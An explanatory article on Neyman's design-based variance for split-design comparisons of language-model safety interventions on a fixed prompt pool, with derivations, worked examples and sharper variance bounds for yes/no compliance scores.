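# Neyman's design-based variance for comparing safety interventions on a fixed set of prompts, and when robust standard errors are valid

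## The comparison, the fixed set of prompts and the sources of chance

Neyman's design-based variance measures how much the result of a randomised experiment would tend to vary if the experimenter repeated the random assignment with the same units and treatments. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman derived it in 1923 for agricultural trials, in which the units were plots of land and the treatments were crop varieties. "Design-based" means that the probabilities come from the random assignment in the experiment's design, not from sampling a larger population of plots.

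The same calculation is relevant to a common task in AI safety, which is testing a possible safety intervention on a language model, such as extra training, an output filter, or added instructions. An evaluator runs a list of harmful requests with and without the intervention, counts how often the model complies, and reports the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes such a comparison, in which safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the model receives before the conversation starts) improved the handling of harmful requests on the company's chat site.

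A difference like that needs a margin of error. Evaluators often use the robust, or sandwich, standard error, which comes from a regression and does not assume that every observation's outcome has the same variance. Whether it is correct depends on what the evaluator treats as random.

### The prompt pool and the running example

The prompt pool is the fixed list of N prompts or tasks in the evaluation. The baseline variant is the model without the intervention, and the intervention variant is the model with it. A human or automated judge scores each response 1 if the model complies with the harmful request and 0 if it does not, so a lower average score means a safer model.

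Each prompt i has two potential outcomes: Y_i(0), its score under the baseline variant, and Y_i(1), its score under the intervention variant. Each outcome is defined whether or not anyone runs the prompt under that variant. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, treat such pairs as fixed attributes of the unit that do not depend on the assignment. Lin, Dudoit and colleagues (2024), in *From urn models to box models*, recommend an illustration from an introductory textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. A box holds one ticket per subject, and each ticket has two numbers on it. Assigning the subject to a treatment reveals one number, while the other stays hidden.

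Suppose the box holds 400 tickets, of four kinds:

| Baseline outcome Y_i(0) | Intervention outcome Y_i(1) | Effect Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 80 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 260 |

The model complies with 120 of the 400 prompts under the baseline variant, a rate of 30%, and with 60 under the intervention variant, a rate of 15%. The average effect, written τ, is the mean of the individual effects over the pool:

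τ = (1/N) Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)] = (20 − 80)/400 = −0.15

That is a net fall of 15 percentage points, even though there are 20 prompts on which the intervention makes the model comply when it would otherwise have refused. Lin and colleagues repeat a warning about such averages from a 1970 textbook by Hodges and Lehmann. If a drug speeds recovery by two months in half the patients and slows it by two months in the rest, its average effect is zero, and the important question is whom it helps. The spread of effects between prompts also matters for the margin of error, because it appears in Neyman's formula.

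The numbers are invented but realistic in size. HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 400 items. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the scores of 81 models on it and found an average pass rate of 67%, where a response passed only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect mark.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

An evaluator who knew all 800 numbers in the box could calculate τ exactly. A real study usually reveals only some of them, so the evaluator has to estimate τ. If the study were repeated many times, the estimates would vary. Their standard deviation is the standard error, and the square of the standard error is the variance. With only one study, the evaluator has to estimate the standard error from the same data used to estimate τ.

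The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, the formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives for comparing two models. Coverage is how often, over repetitions of the study, the interval contains its target. If a nominal 95% interval has 80% coverage, it is too short, and an evaluator who relies on it will report nonexistent effects more often than the 95% label implies. For an estimate of −15 points, a standard error of 4 points gives an interval from −22.8 to −7.2. A standard error of 8 points gives −30.7 to +0.7, which includes zero, so the intervention may have no effect.

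All of these definitions rely on the idea of repeating the study, but none specifies what changes from one repeat to the next.

### Three sources of chance

The first source of chance is the assignment of prompts to variants. Suppose the evaluator sends 200 prompts, picked at random, to the baseline variant and the other 200 to the intervention variant. There are about 10^119 ways to do this. Of the 400 prompts, the model would comply with 120 under the baseline variant and 60 under the intervention variant. In one assignment, the baseline group contains 66 of those 120 and the intervention group contains 28 of those 60, so the evaluator sees compliance rates of 33% and 14%, a difference of −19 points. In another, the counts are 55 and 33, and the difference is −11 points. The prompts and the model's behaviour on them are identical in both cases, so the two results differ only because of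 the assignment.

The choice of prompts is a separate matter. If the evaluator had written or collected 400 other requests of the same sort, the box would hold different tickets and τ would be different. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. But some repeats would use the same prompts, as when a second team downloads the same public benchmark.

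So whether this source counts depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The fixed-pool target is the average effect on these N prompts only. The wider-population target is the average effect over a larger population from which the prompts are treated as drawn. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for single models in its *New Report* (2026). It calls performance on the questions in the benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance across similar questions "generalized accuracy", and it warns that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

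Researchers disagree about which target matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, holds that on most evaluations people care about an underlying ability and not the particular questions, so a margin of error that ignores the choice of questions is too small. Abadie and colleagues object when researchers who have data on every unit they care about still report standard errors that only make sense for an imaginary larger population. They advise researchers to define what they want to estimate first and then choose a method that fits. That seems right for safety work, where the target will vary. For a developer checking whether a patch fixed a known list of failures, the target is that fixed pool, but a developer who wants to predict behaviour on future users' requests has a wider target, and a list written by a few specialists may be a poor sample of it.

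Generation noise is variation in a model's output to the same prompt between runs. A language model draws each piece of its text at random from a probability distribution, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely pieces more likely to be drawn. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four modest-sized open-weight models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest next piece of text, the label changed across seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes these remaining changes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge, so some of the apparent generation noise comes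 from the scoring.

A rerun can therefore change the result even when the prompts and the assignment are held fixed. The numbers on the tickets in the running example are all 0 or 1, which assumes that a rerun would return the same score. With generation noise, each number becomes a probability of compliance.

*Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for applied economists, presents the first two sources as missing-data problems. The missing data are the units nobody collected when the units are a sample, and the collected units' outcomes under the treatments they were not assigned when the assignment is random. Generation noise fits the same description, because the responses that the model could have given but did not are also missing data.

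### The split design and the same-prompt design

In the split design, the evaluator randomly assigns each prompt to one variant and so observes only 400 of the 800 potential outcomes in the example. In the same-prompt design, the evaluator gives every prompt to both variants and observes all 800.

AI evaluations normally follow the same-prompt design, which is easier to use with software than with people or fields. Wang points out that a person cannot completely forget earlier thoughts and a doctor cannot undo a treatment, whereas a model can answer the same question afresh any number of times. This design leaves nothing to reassign, so the first source of chance disappears. If the outputs are also deterministic and the target is the fixed pool, the evaluator observes the difference of −15 points exactly and the standard error is zero. Anyone who applies Neyman's variance to an ordinary benchmark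 comparison therefore has to explain what it measures.

Cost is a weaker reason to split the prompts than it seems. The split design needs 400 runs instead of 800, and a single run of an AI agent on a long task can be expensive. But with a budget of 400 runs, the evaluator could also pick 200 prompts at random and run both variants on each. For the fixed-pool target, this is more precise than splitting whenever prompts that get compliance under one variant tend to get it under the other, as they do in the running example.

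The stronger reason is that some tasks can be done only once. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects. For nearly all of these, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools. A programmer who has fixed a bug cannot fix it again without knowing the answer, so the researchers could measure each task's completion time with AI allowed or without it, but not both. Tasks on which the developers could use AI took 19% longer.

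A follow-up shows that the result depends on which tasks enter the pool. METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and concluded that its data were an unreliable guide to the effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of them. Random assignment balances only the tasks that developers submit, and that balance is lost when they drop tasks after seeing the assignment.

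The same limit applies to live traffic. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) emphasises that a deployed system can generate two answers to a user's message, but if the user sees only one, the reaction to the other stays unknown. Ordinary usage logs do not remove the need to randomise. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a router, a program that decides which model answers each query. If the router sends the harder prompts to the larger model, a comparison of average scores will make that model look worse than it is.

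### Two assumptions behind the notation

Writing a prompt's outcomes as Y_i(0) and Y_i(1) requires two assumptions. The first is that a prompt's outcome does not depend on which variants the other prompts were assigned to. The second is that each variant is a single, well-defined system, so "the intervention variant" cannot cover two different filters or a model that the provider updated halfway through the evaluation. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, trace the standard wording of both assumptions to the statistician Donald Rubin. According to Lin and colleagues, Neyman had left the first one implicit.

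Aronow and colleagues call these strong claims, because they greatly limit the number of potential outcomes. Under both assumptions, 400 prompts and two variants give 800 potential outcomes. Without the first, each prompt could have a different outcome under each of the 10^119 possible assignments, so it would no longer have a single score under the baseline variant. Both assumptions are plausible when the prompts are run in separate conversations with an unchanging model. They are less plausible when agents share an environment or when the two variants are different models.

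### Positions on what is random

Four positions lead to different standard errors for the same scores. Neyman treats only the assignment as random and the pool as the entire population of interest. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Design-Based Uncertainty for Quasi-Experiments*, consider this view potentially more appealing when the data cover every unit, such as all 50 US states. Miller treats the prompts as a sample, so the margin of error has to allow for questions outside it. A third position is that the prompts are fixed and the outputs vary, so the noise to measure is generation noise. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST source for the two kinds of accuracy, want evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model of how the scores arise and to disclose its assumptions.

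## Only the assignment is random: Neyman's variance

Neyman's position needs the fewest assumptions of the four positions on what is random, because the evaluator sets all the probabilities it uses. In a split design, the evaluator knows how likely each possible division of the prompts was. Chattopadhyay and Imbens (2025), in *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments*, link the growing interest in design-based methods to this control, which gives the margin of error a transparent basis.

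### The case for relying on the assignment

The main alternative treats the prompts as draws from a larger population. Aronow and colleagues count such populations among the "largely allegorical notions" of model-based statistics, and the assumption is often a poor fit for a pool of harmful requests. A red team (people who attack the model to find its weaknesses) might write some requests, copy others from a public list, and add twenty rewordings of whichever one worked best. These requests weren't drawn at random from any population, and there is no way to say how similar the outcomes of the twenty rewordings should be.

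Neyman's approach does not require knowing how the prompts depend on one another. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) recommends design-based methods when the dependence between units is hard to describe, because these methods make no assumptions about it. In the box of tickets, twenty rewordings of a prompt are twenty tickets with fixed numbers on them. If the evaluator assigns each prompt individually, the assignment probabilities are the same whether or not those numbers are alike.

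The evaluator also doesn't have to rely on a possibly wrong statistical model of the scores. *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities* (Freidling, 2026) makes this point and adds that claims about a wider population still need a sampling assumption.

The evaluator must also have assigned the prompts at random. Lin and colleagues quote a 1959 textbook by the statistician Henry Scheffé, who wrote that randomisation bases the inference on something that happened rather than on "wishful thinking". The inference has no such basis if the evaluator gives the first 200 prompts in the file to one variant and the last 200 to the other.

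### Neyman's urns

Neyman wrote the 1923 paper in Polish, and Dabrowska and Speed translated it into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). Neyman imagined one urn for each crop variety. Each urn holds one ball for every plot, labeled with the plot's number and the yield that the variety would give there. Drawing a ball corresponds to sowing that variety on that plot and seeing the yield. Since a plot can grow only one variety, each draw also removes the balls with the same plot number from all the other urns.

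Agricultural writers of the time treated the yields of different plots as independent measurements of one true yield, each with a random error. Many concluded that probability theory applied only if the yields followed the normal distribution. Neyman called this a misunderstanding. In the urn scheme the yields can have any distribution, because the randomness comes from drawing from the urns.

Neyman's urns were a model, as Lin and colleagues point out, and he did not tell farmers to randomise. The model is equivalent to what statisticians now call a completely randomised experiment, in which every division of the units into groups of the chosen sizes is equally likely. The split design is an experiment of this kind with two urns, one for each variant of the language model.

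### Deriving the variance

Let Z_i equal 1 if prompt i goes to the intervention variant and 0 if it goes to the baseline variant. The evaluator sends n₁ prompts to the intervention variant and n₀ to the baseline variant, with n₁ + n₀ = N. The natural estimate of τ is the difference between the two groups' mean scores:

τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ Z_i Y_i(1) − (1/n₀) Σ (1 − Z_i) Y_i(0)

Everything on the right is a fixed number except the Z_i. Each prompt has probability n₁/N of going to the intervention variant and n₀/N of going to the baseline variant, so the average of τ̂ over all possible assignments is

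E(τ̂) = (1/n₁) Σ (n₁/N) Y_i(1) − (1/n₀) Σ (n₀/N) Y_i(0) = τ

The estimate is therefore unbiased, whatever the prompts are and however the scores are distributed.

The variance depends on three measures of spread across the pool. Write Ȳ(1) and Ȳ(0) for the mean potential outcomes over all N prompts. Then

S₁² = Σ [Y_i(1) − Ȳ(1)]² / (N − 1)

S₀² = Σ [Y_i(0) − Ȳ(0)]² / (N − 1)

S_τ² = Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) − τ]² / (N − 1)

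S₁² and S₀² measure how much scores vary across prompts under each variant, and S_τ² measures how much the effect varies across prompts. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N keeps the final formula simple.

The derivation below fills in a proof from Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). It begins by collecting everything that multiplies Z_i:

τ̂ = Σ Z_i c_i − (1/n₀) Σ Y_i(0), where c_i = Y_i(1)/n₁ + Y_i(0)/n₀

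The second sum is the same in every assignment, so all the variance comes from Σ Z_i c_i, the total of the c_i over the n₁ prompts that get the intervention.

Each Z_i has variance n₁n₀/N². The Z_i are not independent, because a prompt that takes one of the n₁ places leaves fewer for the rest. The covariance of any two is −n₁n₀/[N²(N − 1)]. Now let d_i be c_i minus the mean of all the c_i. Using d_i in place of c_i shifts the total by a constant and leaves its variance alone. And since the d_i add up to zero, the sum of the products d_i d_j over all pairs with i ≠ j equals −Σ d_i². So

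Var(τ̂) = {n₁n₀/N² + n₁n₀/[N²(N − 1)]} Σ d_i² = {n₁n₀/[N(N − 1)]} Σ d_i²

Expanding the squares gives

Var(τ̂) = [n₀/(N n₁)] S₁² + [n₁/(N n₀)] S₀² + (2/N) S₁₀

Here S₁₀ is the covariance of the two potential outcomes, Σ [Y_i(1) − Ȳ(1)][Y_i(0) − Ȳ(0)] / (N − 1). It is positive when the prompts that get compliance under one variant tend to get it under the other. Because each effect is a difference of two outcomes, S_τ² = S₁² + S₀² − 2S₁₀. Substituting for 2S₁₀ and collecting terms leaves Neyman's variance:

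Var(τ̂) = S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_τ²/N

### The negative term

Without its last term, the effect-variation term S_τ²/N, this is the textbook formula for comparing independent samples from two infinite populations. A split design has one finite pool, and its two groups are not independent, because a prompt in one group cannot be in the other. The effect-variation term corrects for both differences.

Lin and colleagues repeat an explanation from the textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, which describes the ordinary formula as "two mistakes that cancel". One mistake is to treat each group as if the evaluator had returned every ticket to the box before drawing the next. This overstates the variance of each group's mean. For the intervention group, the correct variance is S₁²/n₁ times (1 − n₁/N), which would be zero if the group were the entire pool. The other mistake is to ignore the covariance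 between the two groups' means, which understates the variance of the difference when S₁₀ is positive. The overstatement exceeds the understatement by S_τ²/N, which is never negative.

Oddly, τ̂ varies less when the effect varies more across prompts. Ding's textbook explains this through the covariance. Suppose the prompts that break the baseline variant also tend to break the intervention variant. If chance puts many of them in the intervention group, that group's compliance rate goes up. The baseline group's rate goes down because it has fewer of them, and both changes push the estimate in the same direction. If the prompts that break one variant tend not to break the other, the two changes offset each other and the estimate stays closer to τ.

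### A check on four prompts

A pool of four prompts is small enough to list every assignment. Let the baseline outcomes be 1, 1, 1, 0 and the intervention outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0. The intervention stops the model complying with prompts 1 and 3 and changes nothing on prompts 2 and 4, so τ = −0.5. With two prompts per variant there are six equally likely assignments:

| Prompts given the intervention | Intervention mean | Baseline mean | Estimate τ̂ |
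|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The six estimates average −0.5, as they should. Four differ from that average by 0.5 and two equal it, so the variance is (4 × 0.25)/6 = 1/6.

In the formula, S₁² and S₀² are both 1/4, and the effects of −1, 0, −1 and 0 give S_τ² = 1/3. The variance is then (1/4)/2 + (1/4)/2 − (1/3)/4 = 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, the same as the count. The ordinary two-sample formula gives 1/4.

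### The part that no split design reveals

An evaluator has to estimate the quantities in the formula from data. Two of them, S₁² and S₀², are easy to estimate. The intervention group is a random sample of the pool, so the variance of its observed scores, s₁² (with divisor n₁ − 1), equals S₁² on average. Likewise, s₀², from the baseline group, equals S₀² on average.

S_τ² is different because it depends on how the two numbers on each ticket are paired, and the evaluator sees only one of them. Suppose the baseline outcomes in the four-prompt pool stay at 1, 1, 1, 0, but the intervention outcomes are rearranged to 0, 0, 0, 1. The compliance rates are the same as before, and so are τ, S₁² and S₀². But the effects are now −1, −1, −1 and +1, so S_τ² = 1 and the variance is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, compared with 1/6 under the original pairing. All six assignments give an estimate of exactly −0.5. Aronow,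 Green and Lee (2014) note in *Sharp Bounds on the Variance in Randomized Experiments* that in general the variance has no unbiased estimator, nor a consistent one, which would get arbitrarily close to the truth as the pool grew.

Neyman faced a version of the same problem. His formula contains r, the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot, which he had no direct way to calculate. He advised setting r = 1, its largest possible value, which suits varieties that respond to the soil in the same way.

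Current practice is to leave out the effect-variation term. What remains is the Neyman estimator:

V̂ = s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀

S_τ² is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so V̂ is conservative, meaning that on average it is at least as large as the true variance. In the original four-prompt pool, V̂ is 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 over the six assignments in the table. These values average 1/4, which exceeds the true variance by S_τ²/N = 1/12.

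Two of those six values are zero, so in this four-prompt example V̂ is much too small a third of the time. It is conservative only on average over assignments. With hundreds of prompts and a fair number of compliant responses, V̂ varies little from one assignment to the next.

The Neyman estimator has no excess when S_τ² = 0, meaning the intervention has the same effect on every prompt. On a graded scale of harm, this could happen, at least roughly, if an intervention lowered every score by one point. With scores of 0 and 1, the condition is very restrictive because each effect is −1, 0 or +1. A uniform effect then means that the intervention either changes no prompt or switches every prompt from compliance to refusal (or the reverse). Any intervention that fixes some prompts and leaves others unchanged makes V̂ too large on average. If the intervention changes nothing, there is no excess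 to lower the false-alarm rate, so the rate is about nominal.

Ding's textbook illustrates all this with a simulation of 100 units, 60 of them treated. It uses three pools with the same kind of outcomes under each treatment but pairs the outcomes differently:

| Pairing of the outcomes | True variance | Average estimate V̂ | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect on every unit | 0.036 | 0.036 | 94.7% |
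| Unrelated | 0.020 | 0.036 | 98.9% |
| High outcomes paired with low ones | 0.007 | 0.036 | 100.0% |

The estimator gives the same answer each time, while the true variance falls to about a fifth of it.

### The running example with 200 prompts per variant

The running example's compliance rates of 30% and 15% give S₀² = 0.2105 and S₁² = 0.1278. The effect is −1 on 80 prompts, +1 on 20 and 0 on the other 300, so S_τ² = 0.2281. With 200 prompts per variant,

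Var(τ̂) = 0.1278/200 + 0.2105/200 − 0.2281/400 ≈ 0.00112

The true standard error is the square root of this variance, or 3.35 percentage points. Without the effect-variation term, the variance is about 0.00169, so the evaluator will typically report a standard error of about 4.11 points.

The ordinary formula is wrong in two ways. Treating the groups as draws with replacement adds about 0.00085 to the variance here, and ignoring the covariance between the groups subtracts only about 0.00028. The correlation between the two outcomes is 0.34, well below the 1 that Neyman advised researchers to assume.

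One assignment described earlier produced compliance rates of 33% and 14%. From those data alone, V̂ gives a standard error of 4.14 points and a 95% interval from −27.1 to −10.9. Another assignment produced rates of 27.5% and 16.5%, with a standard error of 4.12 points and a 95% interval from −19.1 to −2.9. Both intervals contain the true effect of −15 points. If the normal approximation holds, intervals based on a standard error of 4.11 points would contain the true effect in about 98% of all assignments.

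### The cost of a conservative estimate

An interval that is 23% too long reduces the study's power, which here is the chance that the interval excludes zero on the correct side. For the effect of −15 points, power is above 99% with the true standard error and about 98% with the Neyman estimator. If the effect were only −7.5 points and both standard errors stayed the same, power would be 61% with the true standard error and 43% with the Neyman estimator.

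The evaluator would need about 600 prompts of the same mix, instead of 400, to bring the reported standard error down to 3.35 points. Aronow and colleagues made a similar calculation for a fundraising trial with 1,561 people. With the usual variance estimator, the trial would have needed more than 100 extra people to report a variance as low as the one given by a tighter upper bound that they derived.

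Neyman thought this was a serious defect. He wrote that the standard formulas gave a standard deviation that was "usually too large", and he suspected that researchers had often dismissed real differences between varieties as random fluctuations. He concluded that comparing average yields from several plots "has to be considered inaccurate". Lin and colleagues compare four later textbooks and find that all take a more positive view of the result than Neyman did. In one of them, Thad Dunning says that slightly large standard errors are good for anyone who wants to be cautious about causal claims.

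How much a safety evaluator should worry about an overestimated standard error depends on the claim. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new filter reduces harmful compliance. If the standard error is too large, the developer may have to collect more prompts or delay a useful filter, but if it is too small, the developer may rely on a filter whose apparent benefit is largely due to chance. Most evaluators would prefer a standard error that is too large, and the Neyman estimator tends to err in that direction.

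The preference for conservative intervals reverses when the evaluator is looking for harm. Ding's textbook gives the example of a drug trial whose outcome is a side effect, where a conservative interval can lead researchers to underreport harm to patients. The same problem arises when a developer checks whether an update meant to make the model more helpful has also made it comply with more harmful requests. The interval may include zero only because V̂ is too large, so the evaluator should look at how far it extends towards harm and should not treat "no significant increase" as evidence that the update is safe.

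### The normal approximation

The variance formula is exact for pools of any size. A 95% interval also depends on the shape of the distribution of τ̂, because the multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. The usual justification for using 1.96 is a central limit theorem, which shows that averages of many random quantities are approximately normal.

Neyman knew of central limit theorems for independent observations and for some kinds of dependent ones, but none that covered his linked urns. He reported that differences between sampled plots agreed fairly well with the normal curve in practice, and he used it but warned that this was "not properly justified". Madow in 1948, Erdős and Rényi in 1959 and Hájek in 1960 proved the missing theorems for random samples without replacement from a finite population. Li and Ding (2016), in *General forms of finite population central limit theorems*,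 extended the results to experiments with several treatments and several outcomes.

In plain terms, the finite-population central limit theorem states that in a large pool, the values of τ̂ over all possible assignments follow an approximately normal curve centred on τ. A real pool has a fixed size, so the mathematics imagines a sequence of larger and larger pools and asks what happens along it. The version that applies most directly to a split design has three requirements:

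- Each variant's share of the prompts approaches a limit above zero, so that both groups keep growing.
- S₁², S₀² and S₁₀ approach limits.
- No single prompt dominates. The largest squared distance between any prompt's outcome and the mean, divided by N, shrinks towards zero.

The scores need not be normal, and the prompts need not be a random sample. Under the same conditions, and as long as the spread of the scores does not shrink to zero, s₁² and s₀² get close to S₁² and S₀². Li and Ding use this to prove that, in the limit, the interval τ̂ ± 1.96√V̂ covers τ in at least 95% of assignments, and in exactly 95% if the effect is the same on every prompt.

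Scores of 0 and 1 cannot be extreme, since none is more than 1 away from the mean, but one of the two scores can be too rare for a normal approximation to work. Li and Ding point out that the number of 1s in a random sample from a pool of 0s and 1s approaches a normal distribution if and only if the variance of that number grows without limit. In the running example, the number of compliant responses among the 200 baseline prompts has a variance of about 21, which is large enough for a good approximation. If the model complied with only 4 of the 400 prompts, the number could only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a normal curve would describe it badly however many refusals were in the pool.

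Freidling objects to relying on the theorem at all, because it guarantees coverage only in the limit. If the reason for the design-based approach was that no larger population exists, it is unclear what it means for the pool to grow to infinity. One reply is that the growing sequence is only a way to approximate the estimator's distribution over possible assignments of the actual pool, and that what matters is how good the approximation is. Shi and Ding (2022) study this in *Berry-Esseen bounds for design-based causal inference with possibly diverging treatment levels*. A Berry–Esseen bound limits the distance between an estimator's distribution and the normal curve.

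Freidling instead constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage at any pool size, assuming only that the scores lie between known limits, but these intervals are wider. For 400 prompts with scores between 0 and 1, each assigned by a separate fair coin flip, the simplest 95% interval of this kind extends 13.6 points on either side of the estimate, compared with about 8.1 points for the Neyman estimator. With an estimate of −15 points, the interval would run from −28.6 to −1.4 and only just exclude zero. For a pool of this size and these compliance rates, the normal approximation is good enough that few evaluators would accept the wider interval. The objection is much stronger with a few dozen prompts.

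## Sharper variance bounds and other assignment schemes

The Neyman estimator treats the effect-variation term S_τ²/N as zero. In the running example, compliance falls from 30% to 15%. With yes/no scores, that fall cannot come from the same effect on every prompt, so the term must be larger than zero. An evaluator can therefore subtract the smallest value of the term that fits the data. In a large pool, the variance estimate will still be conservative, without any assumption about how the two numbers on each ticket are related.

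### Three lower limits on S_τ²

Because S_τ² = S₁² + S₀² − 2S₁₀ and a split design does not reveal the covariance S₁₀, a lower limit on S_τ² has to come from an upper limit on S₁₀. The crudest lower limit, zero, gives the Neyman estimator.

Neyman's own advice, to set the correlation between the two outcomes to 1, gives a higher limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. So S₁₀ ≤ S₁S₀, and

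S_τ² ≥ S₁² + S₀² − 2S₁S₀ = (S₁ − S₀)²

This limit is above zero whenever the scores are more spread out under one variant than the other. In the running example, S₀ is 0.459 and S₁ is 0.358, so the limit is only 0.010, and the typical standard error falls from 4.11 points to 4.08.

The gain is small because a correlation of 1 is impossible here. Binary scores are perfectly correlated only if every prompt gets the same score under both variants, which would make the two compliance rates equal. With rates of 30% and 15%, the correlation is at most 0.64.

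Aronow and colleagues (2014) derive sharp bounds using the largest covariance that the lists of baseline and intervention outcomes allow. To find it, they sort each list from lowest to highest and pair the values in order.

The covariance is greatest when the baseline and intervention scores are sorted in the same order. To see why, suppose two tickets have baseline scores a < a′ but intervention scores b > b′. Swapping the two intervention scores changes the sum of products from ab + a′b′ to ab′ + a′b, an increase of (a′ − a)(b − b′). Each list still contains the same scores, so the means and the variances S₁² and S₀² are unchanged, but the covariance is higher. Such a swap is possible as long as any two tickets are out of order. By the same argument in reverse, the covariance is smallest when the lists run in opposite orders. These limits are known as Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

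| Pairing of the outcomes | Complies under both | Baseline only | Intervention only | Neither | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pool | 40 | 80 | 20 | 260 | 3.35 |
| Same order | 60 | 60 | 0 | 280 | 3.70 |
| Opposite order | 0 | 120 | 60 | 220 | 2.49 |

All three pools have compliance rates of 30% and 15%. Someone who knew only those rates could say that the standard error is between 2.49 and 3.70 points, and would have to report 3.70 to be safe.

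Statisticians call this bound "sharp", but Harshaw, Middleton and Sävje (2026) point out in *Optimized variance estimation under interference and complex experimental designs* that the word has two meanings. Usually it means that the bound equals the true variance for at least one set of potential outcomes. Even the zero limit is sharp in this sense, because it is exact when the effect is the same on every prompt. Aronow and colleagues use a stronger definition, which requires that for any two lists of outcomes, some pool with those lists has a variance equal to the bound. Someone who knows only the lists therefore can't safely use a smaller number.

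### The formula for yes/no outcomes

James Robins worked out a bound for yes/no outcomes in 1988. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, improve on it with a simple formula:

S_τ²/N ≥ |τ|(1 − |τ|)/(N − 1)

The formula follows from counting the M prompts whose outcomes the intervention changes. Each of these prompts has a squared effect of 1, and the rest have a squared effect of 0, so (N − 1)S_τ² = M − Nτ². A net change of N|τ| prompts requires at least that many individual changes, so M ≥ N|τ|, with equality when every change goes in the same direction, a condition called monotonicity.

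The evaluator therefore calculates the Neyman estimator and subtracts |τ̂|(1 − |τ̂|)/(N − 1). In the running example, the correction is 0.15 × 0.85/399, or about 0.00032. It lowers the estimated variance from 0.00169 to 0.00137 and the standard error from 4.11 points to 3.70. Without the correction, the evaluator would need about 490 prompts of the same mix to report a standard error of 3.70 points.

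The correction removes 56% of the excess variance. The other 44% comes from the 20 prompts on which the intervention backfires. For each of these, one more prompt must improve to keep the net fall in compliance at 60 prompts. We can't tell from the compliance rates how many prompts backfire or how many improve.

Ding and Dasgupta examine a Bayesian method that goes further and assumes the two outcomes are unrelated. In the running example, that assumption would give a standard error of about 2.91 points, below the true 3.35, and the nominal 95% interval would cover the true effect only about 91% of the time. The standard error would be too small because the prompts that break one variant tend to break the other, which the evaluator cannot detect from split-design data. Ding and Dasgupta suggest repeating the Bayesian analysis under a range of assumed associations.

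### What the sharp bound needs from the sample

The Neyman estimator is conservative on average for a pool of any size, but the sharp bound is guaranteed to be conservative only in the limit of a large pool, because the evaluator has to estimate the two lists from the prompts in each group. Aronow and colleagues prove this for a growing pool in which each variant's share of the prompts and the distribution of outcomes converge, and extreme scores do not dominate the variance.

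The risk of subtracting too much is greatest when the intervention does nothing. The correct subtraction is then zero, but the evaluator still subtracts something because τ̂ is rarely exactly zero. With 400 prompts and a compliance rate of 30% under both variants, the subtraction would average about 4% of the true variance.

The amount subtracted also depends on the random assignment. The sharp standard error is 3.65 points in the assignment that produced rates of 33% and 14%, and 3.81 points in the one that produced 27.5% and 16.5%. For effects below 50 points, an assignment that leads to an overestimate of the effect also tends to produce a narrower interval.

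Aronow and colleagues compared the coverage of 95% intervals from the sharp bound and the Neyman estimator by simulating 25 million random assignments with data from the fundraising trial. When they assumed that the new telephone script had no effect on anyone, coverage was 93.7% with the sharp bound and 95.2% with the Neyman estimator. When they assumed that it raised the donations of 16 people by $50 or more, coverage was 96.0% and 97.4%. Although the trial had 1,561 people, donations ranged from nothing to $150 and averaged about $1, so a few large gifts strongly influenced the variance.

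### Adjusted estimates

Evaluators often know something useful about a prompt in advance, such as how an earlier model responded to it. Regression adjustment predicts the scores from this information and then works with the prediction errors. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (Mikhaeil and Green, 2026) extends the sharp bound to adjusted estimates by sorting each group's prediction errors instead of its raw scores.

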